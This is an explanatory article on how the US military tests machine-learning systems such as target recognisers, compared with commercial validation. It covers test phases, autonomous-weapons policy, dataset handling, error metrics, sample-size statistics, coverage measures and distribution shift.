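# Testing military machine-learning systems, and how it differs from commercial validation

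## How military and commercial testing of machine learning differ

Test and evaluation means collecting data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging those data against stated criteria. Armed forces have long tested aircraft, missiles and radios this way before giving them to troops. They now also test machine-learning systems, such as software that picks out vehicles in drone video, sorts radio signals, steers an unmanned boat or helps a weapon find its target. Commercial firms test similar software, with more data and usually more practice, and much of the debate over military testing is about how much of their method applies to military systems. The public documents are mostly American, so the offices and laws described here are those of the United States unless another jurisdiction is named.

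### How a model learns, and why nobody can proofread it

A conventional program is a list of instructions that people wrote, whereas a machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. To train a model that recognises tanks, engineers gather images and people label each one "tank" or "not a tank". The model produces a guess, a formula called the loss measures the gap between the guess and the label, and the procedure adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. After enough repetitions, the model fits its examples. Its makers want it to give correct answers on other images too, so they hold some labelled examples back from training and score the finished model on them to estimate how well it will do.

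An accuracy estimate from test data holds only for data of the same kind. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of vehicles in clear air and 60 per cent in dust. If nine in ten test images show clear air, it will score 91.5 per cent (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60). In a desert where seven images in ten are dusty, the same model will find only 70.5 per cent. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. If the test images contained no dust, the detector would score 95 per cent and the test would not reveal its weakness in dust. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written by a National Academies expert committee at the US Air Force's request, treats it as certain that systems will encounter such shifts.

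In hand-written code, a requirement such as "abort if the seeker loses its target" corresponds to particular lines, and a second engineer can read them to check that they do what they should. A neural network, the kind of model behind most image recognition, cannot be checked this way, because its ability to recognize a tank is spread across millions of numbers that mean nothing individually. A representative of the chip maker NVIDIA, which develops software for self-driving cars, told the committee that its safety engineers assume every such model has some way of failing and know of no formal method for proving one correct.

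Adding a second copy of the unreliable part, the usual engineering remedy, also helps less than one might expect. If two components each fail with probability 10⁻ⁿ, and their failures are independent, both fail together with probability 10⁻²ⁿ. Two parts that each fail one time in a thousand would then fail together one time in a million. But two networks may well fail on the same odd image, in which case their failures are not independent and the probabilities cannot simply be multiplied. NVIDIA's alternative is to pair a network with conventional rule-based software and have a separate arbiter module choose between them. Engineers can claim the lower failure rate for this design only if they can show that the network and the rule-based software share no important cause of failure.

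Testers are left with behavioural evidence. They run the model under many conditions and count its errors. Most of the difficulty lies in inferring from that count how the model will perform under conditions they did not try.

### Developmental, operational and live-fire testing

The Pentagon divides its testing into developmental and operational. Developmental testing takes place during design and checks whether a system meets its technical requirements. In operational testing, typical users work the system in realistic conditions to see whether it does its job in the field. Federal law defines operational testing as a field test that determines the effectiveness and suitability of a weapon "for use in combat by typical military users". *Test and Evaluation* (2024), a review by the Defense Science Board, whose members are outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, equates developmental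 testing with verification, which checks that engineers built what the requirements describe, and operational testing with validation, which checks that the result serves its purpose. A target-recognition model might reach the accuracy in its contract and still fail operational testing because a gunner in gloves cannot dismiss its false alarms fast enough.

In live-fire testing, crews fire real or representative munitions at a system in its combat configuration to see what it withstands, or fire the weapon being tested at suitable targets to see what it destroys.

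Operational and live-fire tests between them answer four questions:

- **Effectiveness:** can a military unit accomplish its mission with the system?
- **Suitability:** can the unit keep the system working and use it safely, given the maintenance, training and supplies it will really have?
- **Survivability:** can the system and its crew avoid attack or withstand it?
- **Lethality:** does the weapon do the intended damage to its target?

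Accuracy on a set of held-back images is at best one ingredient of effectiveness, and it has almost no bearing on suitability.

The phases traditionally run in sequence. In the Air Force process described by the National Academies committee, a design that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes both goes to an operational unit, sometimes years before the service declares it fully capable.

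Who judges the operational test matters as much as where it takes place. From about 1972 the Pentagon's overseer of testing worked under the director of defence research and engineering, inside the organisation responsible for developing new weapons, while the services tested weapons they were trying to buy. Critics objected that this arrangement rewarded easy tests and left troops to discover faults that a realistic trial would have exposed. In 1983 Congress therefore created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) to judge independently whether a weapon was ready for production and for troops. Around 1995 the office also took on live-fire testing. The services still conduct operational tests through their own test agencies, while the office sets policy, monitors the tests and writes its own assessment.

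By statute, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation reports directly to the Secretary of Defense, and Congress receives an annual report. The Defense Science Board also placed the office under the Secretary, but the National Academies committee wrote in a footnote that the director reports to Congress and not to the Secretary. About 270 programmes were on the Pentagon's test oversight list in 2023. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since cut the office's staff.

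### How a company validates a model

A firm that wants to release a new speech or recommendation model first scores the old and new versions on the same held-back data. If the new version scores well, the firm tries it on a fraction of users, perhaps one in a hundred, picked at random. Everyone else keeps the old version, so any difference in complaints or crashes between the groups is probably due to the model. The firm then releases the new version in stages, to a tenth of users, then half, then all, and halts if any measure worsens. Throughout, the software sends back telemetry, which is automatic reporting on how it performs and what inputs it receives. When telemetry reveals a fault, the firm patches the model, restores the previous version or, if the fault is in a physical product, recalls the product.

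Random assignment among real users measures effects more cleanly than most field trials can. The Defense Science Board task force linked the approach to a cycle of building, testing, getting feedback and revising, in which managers encourage teams to fail early and cheaply. But the method is economical because it lets customers find the last faults. That is reasonable when a fault means a poor film recommendation that the firm can withdraw the same afternoon.

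### Where military conditions break the pattern

The clearest difference is that a military system has an opponent trying to make it fail. Some commercial systems, such as spam filters, do too, but a military opponent has a state's resources and may save its best methods for battle. A score on held-back data is an average over the inputs that the collectors happened to gather, whereas an opponent looks for the inputs on which the model does worst and supplies those. The Board's task force noted that an attacker can tamper with the training data, its labels or the model's parameters, or with the test data so that testers draw the wrong conclusion. An attacker can also alter what the sensor sees, as camouflage does. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons already listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. To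 examine these weaknesses, testers need an opposing side that tries to win.

Military data are also scarcer. A car maker can collect data from its customers' daily driving, and some firms record the moments when driver and model disagree, which are the most useful for training. A military cannot routinely observe an enemy's newest radar, and the war in which a system must work may not have begun. Even when a military sensor picks up useful data, the aircraft or vehicle needs equipment to record them in usable form and a way to send them back for training. The National Academies committee pointed out that programme offices have to include these needs in their requirements from the start. Scarcity also forces a trade-off between training and testing, because data reserved for an independent test set never go to the developer for training.

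A system's operating conditions are the range of places, weather, targets, users and enemy actions in which it has to work. A camera on a bottling line has to work over only one conveyor belt. A military drone may fly over terrain its makers did not tune it for and may carry a different sensor after a refit. The Defense Science Board task force warned that a change in the sensor alone can degrade a model. Commercial tools for monitoring and updating models are mostly designed for a constant, fast connection to a data centre. The National Academies committee expected the Air Force to lack such a connection in most of its operating environments, especially in a crisis, and knew of no off-the-shelf product that met the service's needs.

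Fleet size limits how much testers can learn. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Thirty flights without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 10 per cent. A few trials can show that a system is bad, but they are much weaker evidence that it is good. A company whose model handles a million requests a day will see a fault that affects one request in a hundred thousand about ten times a day. A navy with a dozen unmanned boats might not see such a rare fault until the boats are in service.

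When the fault does appear, a firm can restore last week's model, but a military may be unable to undo the harm, for example if a weapon has struck the wrong vehicle. Failed military tests also cost more. The Defense Science Board examined hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and found that recent programmes had replaced gradual tests of components with full-scale flights of complete missiles, most of which failed. Hypersonic flight is not machine learning, but the case shows the risk of copying the speed of commercial development without the cheap early experiments that make it possible.

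Military testing is more independent than commercial testing. A software firm normally tests its own product, while a major American weapon must be tested by people who did not build it, under an office that does not buy it. Even so, an independent tester with an unrepresentative test set will get the wrong answer. The arrangement could also change. A Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget line and operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That would put money and testing under one commander. The provision is only in the Senate's version and is not law.

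The comparison so far has been with consumer software, which is the one most favorable to the military. Any claim that military testing is better than commercial practice has to specify which commercial practice. In civil aviation, regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and developers of its most critical software must trace each requirement to code and to the tests that exercise it. Failures that could destroy the aircraft must be so improbable that engineers work to a limit of about one in a billion flight hours. Neural networks are hard to fit into this process because they have no lines of code to which a requirement can be traced. Developers of self-driving cars, who face a similar problem, replay recorded sensor data with and without added three-dimensional objects, simulate whole journeys, and drive on tracks and public roads. They also check that each data sample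 is a valid example of the inputs the model could meet, and that the collection includes every kind of sample that could affect safety.

### Two official comparisons

The National Academies committee acknowledged that military systems are more complex, more consequential and more heavily regulated than commercial ones, but found industry well ahead in data infrastructure and continuous testing. It reported that firms ready for AI spent heavily at the outset on bringing data together and turning them into datasets. These firms treated model development as a manufacturing process, broke requirements into testable pieces, and kept developing and monitoring their models using fleets in service and large simulations. The committee found that the military had invested heavily in making data accessible but showed little rigour in building and tracking datasets. Its computing infrastructure was ad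 hoc, officials wrote requirements without considering how to test them, and simulations did not scale.

The paper's most persuasive argument is a thought experiment. It supposes that the Air Force has overcome the usual difficulties: the data is complete and labelled, integration is solved, requirements are sensible, and testers have all the equipment they need. The model passes developmental and then operational testing and goes to an operational unit. The process stops there because the unit has neither the trained people nor the infrastructure to monitor, retrain or recertify the model. If that is right, the problem is how the whole process is structured, and improving any single test would not fix it.

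The committee also reported that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI, and that the operational test office had not published formal guidance on the subject. An official from that office told the committee that the department was "not where we need to be". The office published such guidance in December 2024, in a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems. For Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that finds objects in drone footage, one developer built a system that scored competing models on withheld data and cut evaluation from months to hours. Such tools measured a model's accuracy in isolation, but did not yet test how the whole system behaves with the model installed, which is harder.

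This comparison is good evidence of which testing processes exist but weaker evidence of which ones produce safer systems, because it rests on briefings and expert judgement rather than measured outcomes. Much of the industrial evidence came from NVIDIA and from companies that sell testing tools to the Pentagon. The committee studied one military department and did not present its list of differences as complete.

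In August 2024 the Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion after reviewing weapons testing in general, with AI as one of three emerging technologies. Its task force admired the built-in diagnostics of phones and cars, firms' constant monitoring of competitors, and the use of digital twins, which are virtual copies updated to match a real object. According to the operational test office, only 7 per cent of the programmes it oversaw were developing a digital twin. The task force objected most to testing tied to procurement milestones. Planners set requirements early, the adversary adapts, and the system that reaches operational testing some years later is designed for an older threat. The task force expected this rigid approach to fail outright for AI, and it called for monitoring and feedback that continue after fielding.

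In the task force's view, the speed at which the opponent adapts determines how much of the commercial method a programme needs. It judged present methods generally adequate for recognising major combat vehicles, because the vehicles change slowly, training data exist, and testers can measure both correct identifications and false alarms. For jammers against roadside bombs, it recommended largely automated tests under human supervision, because the bombers adapt and a new version of the jammer may be due within days or hours. Electronic warfare that adapts in real time leaves no time for testing between one behaviour and the next, so testers have to examine the guardrails on the system's inputs and outputs in advance.

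### Rules for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued it in November 2012, and the latest version dates from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input, even if an operator supervises it and can intervene. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, as many homing missiles do. These definitions depend on who selects the target, not on the technology, so a weapon can be autonomous without machine learning, and much military machine learning falls outside the directive.

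The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons within its scope to undergo "rigorous" verification and validation and "realistic" operational tests, as quoted by DefenseScoop. The tests must show that a weapon functions as its designers expect in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and uses practicable countermeasures. They must also show that it completes an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else breaks off or gets further input from the operator. The weapon must be robust enough to keep failures improbable and their consequences small, and changes after the initial operational test require further testing. The directive sets no numerical threshold for any of these requirements, so officials have to decide for each programme how much evidence is enough.

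Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies that process to particular weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) observed. The 2023 revision of the policy added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the reviews, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it.

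Test results also go to lawyers. The law of war forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or that cause unnecessary suffering, and Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to review the legality of new weapons. The United States is not a party, but it conducts such reviews under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires them. A lawyer reviewing a rifle can reason largely from its design. The legality of a weapon that recognises its targets by machine learning depends partly on how often it mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, at what range and in what weather. Only tests can supply those error rates, and a legal opinion based on them covers only the conditions tested. Approval after trials in open desert therefore gives little support for use in a city. Even after approval, commanders and operators must still act with appropriate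 care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, as Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but it is unclear from public reporting whether a new version exists, so the January 2023 requirements are the ones to rely on for now.

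Views differ on what a successor policy would change. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presented the memorandum as a way to speed up adoption and ensure that systems are robust and controllable. According to Small Wars Journal, the memorandum also provides for standard test methods for high-security AI systems. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, doubted in a letter to the Pentagon that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks to American troops, including friendly fire. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change. These two views are compatible, because a policy can keep all its test requirements and still leave programmes too little time to meet them.

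Congress and Hegseth have also changed the reviews around the directive. The defence act for fiscal 2026 added provisions on legal reviews to an existing reporting law on lethal autonomous weapons, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. For counter-drone weapons, Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 that calls for legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reported. He issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. A ten-day review can still be careful, but it leaves lawyers little time to ask for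 more trials, so its quality depends on the test data submitted with the request.

The European Union's AI Act imposes testing and documentation duties on high-risk civil systems, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public or private body. A surveillance model sold to both an army and a port authority therefore falls under the Act for its civil use. The Act does not cover a target-recognition model built only for a European army, and the developer's obligations to test that model come from national rules, the contract and the law of war.

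## Tests on held-back data

Scoring a model on held-back examples is the cheapest way to estimate its error rate, because it doesn't require booking a range or flying an aircraft. A computer can score thousands of images in minutes, and testers can repeat the run after every change to the model. The estimate depends heavily on which examples are used, so the American rules for these tests mostly cover who chooses the examples and who may see them.

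### Four datasets and who holds them

Manual 5000.101 (Department of Defense [DoD], 2024), the operational test office's guidance on AI, divides a programme's data into four sets. It focuses on supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and excludes generative AI.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Setting the model's parameters | Developers, with access for testers |
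| Validation | Checking progress during training and choosing settings | Developers, with access for testers |
| Test | Assessing the model once training is complete | Developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | Judging how the model will perform in operations | Testers only |

Developers use the validation set to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers in a network. Despite its name, the set is not used to validate a whole system. Developers try several combinations of settings, score each on the set and keep the best. The best score then slightly overestimates performance, because the chosen settings may suit those particular examples by luck. The test set is meant to give a less biased estimate, but the developers have a copy of it and can gradually fit their model to it if they check the score after every revision.

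The organisations that run operational and live-fire tests therefore withhold the independent test set from developers, and it shares no examples with the other sets. Together with the programme manager, they appoint a "trusted agent" who helps to build and maintain the test data. Testers, however, are supposed to receive the developers' training data and the model's technical specifications, so that they can find out what data the model was trained on. Under the manual, the independent set should also grow over time, follow existing scenarios such as those used in defence planning, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs.

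A test set can share no examples with the training set and still closely resemble it. Neighbouring frames of a drone video, for instance, are almost identical. If a developer shuffles the frames and reserves one in five for testing, nearly every test frame will have a near-duplicate in the training set, and the model can score well by memorising the training frames. Splitting the data by flight, or by site and date, largely avoids this.

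A second official document, DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), says that developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing. They may divide that share again into a test set for themselves and one or more independent sets for outside testers. The guidebook advises checking that the parts are statistically similar. But a random sample from one pool has the same gaps as the pool, so if the pool has no data from dusty conditions, the test set won't either. For this reason, the guidebook also calls for the independent set to include out-of-distribution samples, meaning examples unlike the training data, to show whether the model copes with changing conditions. A programme can follow both documents only if its testers add data from another source to the data they take from the developer's pool.

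Familiar data can also hide that a model has learned the wrong thing. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) examined networks that identify military vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which a moving radar builds from its echoes. It measured how accurate each network remained when given only the background or only the vehicle. The networks relied on the background. SARATR-X, a large model pretrained on radar images, did so more than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and it did not solve the problem of a changed scene. On held-back images from the same sites, a network that recognises a patch of ground can score as well as one that recognises the tank parked on it. To distinguish the two, testers need images of the same vehicles at new sites.

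Someone also has to check the data before a model is scored on them. If 2 per cent of the labels are wrong, a perfect model will score only 98 per cent. DoD's guidebook distinguishes verifying data, which means checking that they are correct, properly labelled and free of tampering, from validating them, which means checking that they cover the mission and reflect how often things happen in it. A department-wide instruction also requires accreditation of the data for a stated use. When the guidebook appeared in February 2025, the department had issued no official guidance on how to meet that requirement. According to the guidebook, testers were expected to insist on being the accrediting authority for the independent set. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), a briefing on the guidebook that June, announced plans for a second edition.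 The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's training university for procurement staff, lists no such edition in its entries up to April 2026.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

Suppose analysts cut satellite imagery into 10,000 tiles, 10 of which contain a missile launcher. A model raises an alarm on 9 of those 10 tiles and on 1 per cent of the 9,990 empty tiles, which is about 100 false alarms. Under DoD's manual, test strategies should include three measures, and this model's performance looks very different depending on which one is used.

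Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct. The model is right about 9 launchers and roughly 9,890 empty tiles, so its accuracy is 99 per cent. Recall is the share of real targets that the model finds, here 9 out of 10, or 90 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are real:

9 / (9 + 99.9) ≈ 0.083

Only about 8 per cent of the alarms are real, and an analyst will open about twelve alarmed tiles for each launcher.

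Accuracy is the least useful of these figures when targets are rare. A program that never raised an alarm would be right on 9,990 tiles and score 99.9 per cent, a higher score than the model's, but it would find no launchers. DoD's guidebook gives a similar example, an imaginary terrorism predictor that always forecasts no attack.

A less obvious problem with precision is that it depends on how common targets are in the test data. Testers who are short of launcher images may collect as many as they can and match them with an equal number of empty tiles. On 500 launchers and 500 empty tiles, the same model would raise 450 true alarms and 5 false ones, giving a precision of 99 per cent, although its recall and false-alarm rate would be unchanged. A precision figure therefore means little without the proportion of targets in the test data. Testers can report recall and the false-alarm rate separately,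 then calculate precision for the density of targets they expect in operations. In the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to 0.09 per cent for half the alarms to be real.

Developers can trade precision against recall. A classifier normally produces a score for each tile and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. If developers lower the threshold, the model finds more launchers but raises more false alarms. The F1 score, the best-known measure that combines precision and recall, is their harmonic mean and treats them as equally important. According to the guidebook, they rarely are in a mission, where some levels of precision or recall are unacceptable whatever the other figure is. A precision of 8 per cent might be acceptable to an analyst with time to check every alarm, but not to a commander whose weapon fires on the alarm. The guidebook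 advises testers to settle the balance with the troops who will use the system, and to check that the developers trained the model for it.

### How much evidence a test set holds

The figure of 3/n for the possible failure rate after n flawless trials is an approximation to an exact calculation. If a system succeeds in each trial with probability R, it succeeds in n independent trials in a row with probability Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R at 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough trials that a system no better than R would pass them all by luck at most 5 per cent of the time:

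Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

A claim of 99 per cent reliability needs 299 trials with no failures, and a claim of 99.9 per cent needs 2,995. Each further nine multiplies the number of trials by about ten. The 99 per cent claim needs 473 trials if one failure is allowed.

The calculation applies to each error rate separately, and a large test set may contain very few of the cases that matter. In the launcher example, if errors on the 9,990 empty tiles are independent, the false-alarm rate is between about 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. The recall estimate comes from only 10 launchers, and finding 9 of them is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Reporting "10,000 images tested" would be accurate but misleading about how precisely the test measured the chance of missing a launcher.

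Repeated use of a test set weakens the claim further. A model whose true reliability is exactly 99 per cent has roughly a 5 per cent chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. If a developer submits 20 such models, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Successive versions of one model tend to make the same errors, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above the 5 per cent that the certificate implies. This is the statistical case for keeping the independent set away from developers and not scoring every new version on it.

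All of these figures assume independent trials, which video frames are not. If a vehicle is half hidden by a tree in one frame, it will probably be half hidden in the next. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of frames by a factor that depends on m, the number of frames in each pass over the target, and ρ, the correlation between errors within a pass. A ρ of 0 means that frames from one pass are no more alike than frames from different passes. A ρ of 1 means that the model gets every frame in a pass right or every frame wrong. The effective number of frames is

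n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A test set might contain 3,000 frames from 30 passes of 100 frames each, with a within-pass correlation of 0.5. The divisor is then 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 3,000 frames carry as much information as about 59 independent ones. If the model made no mistakes, a tester who ignored the correlation would claim a reliability of 99.9 per cent, but 59 independent trials without a failure support only 95 per cent. The correction is exact for the uncertainty of an average and only approximate for a run without failures, but the difference between the two reliability figures is too large for the approximation to matter much.

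Recording more frames on the same 30 passes would barely help, because with a correlation of 0.5 the effective number of frames can never exceed 60. Flying 60 passes and keeping 50 frames from each would also give 3,000 frames, but they would carry as much information as about 118 independent ones. A test budget is therefore better spent on new passes, preferably over new sites, than on longer recordings, although new passes cost more. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which deals with defence systems, notes that testers may need more data than they can feasibly collect.

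### Counting the conditions in a test set

Three thousand independent frames would still be poor evidence about night operations if they were all taken in daylight. Testers can check for such gaps with combinatorial coverage, a measure adapted from software testing. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, published in 2022, defines it as the share of all valid combinations of t conditions that appear in a dataset. When t is 2, it measures the share of valid pairs of conditions that appear.

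Suppose a drone's camera has to work over desert and over towns, by day and by night, in clear air and in dust. There are three ways to pair these factors (terrain with light, terrain with air, light with air), and each has four combinations, so there are 12 pairs to cover. Here are two test sets, each with four kinds of image:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Image type 1 | desert, day, clear | desert, day, clear |
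| Image type 2 | desert, night, clear | desert, night, dust |
| Image type 3 | town, day, clear | town, day, dust |
| Image type 4 | desert, day, dust | town, night, clear |
| Pairs covered | 9 of 12 (75%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |

Set A contains each individual condition at least once, so it would pass a simple checklist, but it has no towns at night, no towns in dust and no dust at night. Set B covers all the pairs of conditions with the same number of image types, but it includes only four of the eight possible triples and has no dusty towns at night. Counting pairs keeps the task manageable, because ten factors with four values each make more than a million full combinations but only 720 pairs.

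Officials have some discretion over which pairs count as "valid" under the definition. If they decide that the drone will never fly over a town at night, 11 valid pairs remain and the coverage of Set A rises to 82 per cent with no new images. That may be proper, but the approval must then include the restriction.

A related measure gives the share of combinations in the test set that are missing from the training set, so 0 means the model has seen every combination before and 1 means it has seen none. If developers train on Set A and testers use Set B, three of the 12 pairs are new and the value is 0.25. If they swap the sets, the value is 0, and the test will not measure how the model handles an unfamiliar pair.

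It is less settled whether such counts predict errors. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) reports that the usefulness of these metrics depends heavily on the dataset, and that they predict classification errors better after metric learning, a technique that trains a model to place similar inputs close together. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025), a defence research group, demonstrated a coverage tool called CODEX on a model that classifies radio signals. This is a practical step, but computing coverage for a military model does not establish that high coverage means few errors.

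DoD's guidebook raises a more basic objection, that designed experiments and coverage methods tend to overstate how predictable a neural network is. Test planners normally choose a limited number of points and estimate what happens between them, which works if performance changes smoothly. An aircraft's performance mostly does, and engineers know where it does not, such as near the speed of sound. Nobody has a comparable theory for neural networks, which may fail at scattered points throughout their range. The guidebook recommends measuring average performance with the usual statistics and searching for the worst cases separately, using each test result to choose the next input.

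### The Air Force targeting experiment

The best-known military example of a model failing on unfamiliar data comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Defense One first reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, and a news round-up in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Ukraine defense* (2021), had picked up the story by 13 December 2021. An experimental target-recognition program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the overhead data.

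The 90 per cent in the headline was the confidence the program assigned to its own answers, not a measured accuracy. Only 25 per cent of those answers were correct. Simpson found the overconfidence more worrying than the low score, and he blamed the training data.

Defense One reported that the program had performed well under the original conditions but gave no figure, so the size of the drop is unknown. The article does not name the model, cite a test report or explain what counted as a correct answer when several missiles were in view. It also omits the number of images, so readers cannot judge how precise the 25 per cent figure is. For example, 5 right out of 20 would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between 9 and 49 per cent. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so a reader cannot tell which of them caused the drop. The article calls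 the change a subtle tweak, but a move from an oblique view to a near-vertical one seems larger than that. Military Times later described the 25 per cent as the result "in real conditions", although the original article mentions only data from a second sensor and does not describe a field trial.

The anecdote is credible because the official who told it had no obvious reason to make his own service look bad. It shows that this kind of failure happened once, but not how common it is or how much accuracy a system will lose from a given change of view.

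Research on radar images answers some of the questions the anecdote leaves open, because researchers could change one thing at a time. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes a standard test that uses images taken at a depression angle of 17° for training and 15° for testing (the depression angle is how steeply the radar looks down). Harder versions test at 30° and 45°. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* reports that networks now score about 99 per cent under the standard conditions. Its experiments used 14 different sets of training angles with the same amount of training data, tested each on every angle left out of the set, and repeated the training three times from different random starts. Accuracy depended on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle, not on how many angles the training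 set contained. A score of 99 per cent at 15° is therefore weak evidence that a model trained at 17° will work at 45°.

The same experiments showed a problem for anyone building a library of enemy vehicles. When most types had training images at the test angle and one did not, the model became worse at recognising that type and mostly assigned its images to the other types. Armies have plenty of pictures of their own vehicles and few of the enemy's newest ones. Adding images of the common types could raise the average score while making the rare type harder to recognise, which is a good reason to report results for each type separately.

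### What the score leaves out

A score holds only for the conditions that the testers sampled, so adding more examples of the same kind reduces uncertainty about performance in those conditions but not in others. No statistic computed from a test set can reveal a kind of terrain or decoy that its collectors never thought of.

The model's own confidence is not a dependable warning either. Testers can check it on held-back data by seeing whether about 90 per cent of the answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right. A model may pass that check and still be badly overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. *Severe but Harmless* (2026), a study of forecasting models, cites earlier research in which uncertainty estimates became unreliable after the data shifted.

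A data test also leaves out most of the weapon system, usually including the camera, the radio link and the operator. The model tested may differ slightly from the one deployed, because engineers often compress a network to fit the small computer on a drone. DoD's manual tells testers to consider how compression or conversion affects performance, and puts its emphasis on the model as part of the complete system.

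### Measuring the distance to operating conditions

Testers want to know how much the conditions they sampled differ from the conditions of use. For judging whether a test is adequate, DoD's manual suggests two kinds of measure, one comparing the test set with the training set and the other comparing it with the operational environment. The manual gives both as examples, without a formula or threshold, and much of the research from 2025 and 2026 is relevant to how to define them.

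One approach treats the two bodies of data as statistical distributions and computes a distance between them. Suppose all the test images come from a depression angle of 17° and all the operational images from 15°. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, takes its maximum value of 1 because the angles do not overlap. It would still be 1 if the operational images came from 45°. The Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, would be 2° in the first case and 28° in the second. The Wasserstein distance is more informative for the radar networks because their accuracy depends on the gap in angle. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tries both of these distances and two others on overhead imagery. It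 uses models trained on one public collection, with two other collections representing shifted conditions.

But a large distance need not mean a large error. If a new camera adds a black border to every frame, the images change a lot, yet a sensible detector may lose no accuracy. A small change to something the detector relies on can make it much less accurate. *Severe but Harmless* summarises the evidence, which is mostly discouraging. Distance-based estimates of accuracy were unreliable for images, and scores that detect shifts predicted error poorly on tabular data. One study of time series did find a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and error across datasets, but if that is an ordinary linear correlation, 0.6 would account for only about 36 per cent of the variation. Distances are probably best used to decide where to collect more labelled data, and accepting one in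 place of an error rate would be unwise.

A second approach describes the test conditions in words and looks for missing ones. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) addresses military testers who have only a final test set and know nothing about the training data, whereas the manual promises them access to it. A vision-language model, which relates images to text, labels each picture with factors such as day or night. The researchers look for gaps that affect performance, generate synthetic images to fill them, and keep the new images if coverage improves. Finding the gaps is useful even without the generated images. Those images are more doubtful evidence, because improved coverage does not establish that a detector will make the same errors on an artificial night scene as on a real one. According to DoD's guidebook, results from synthetic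 data carry over only if the data share the relevant correlations with the real world, and usually nobody knows in advance which correlations are relevant.

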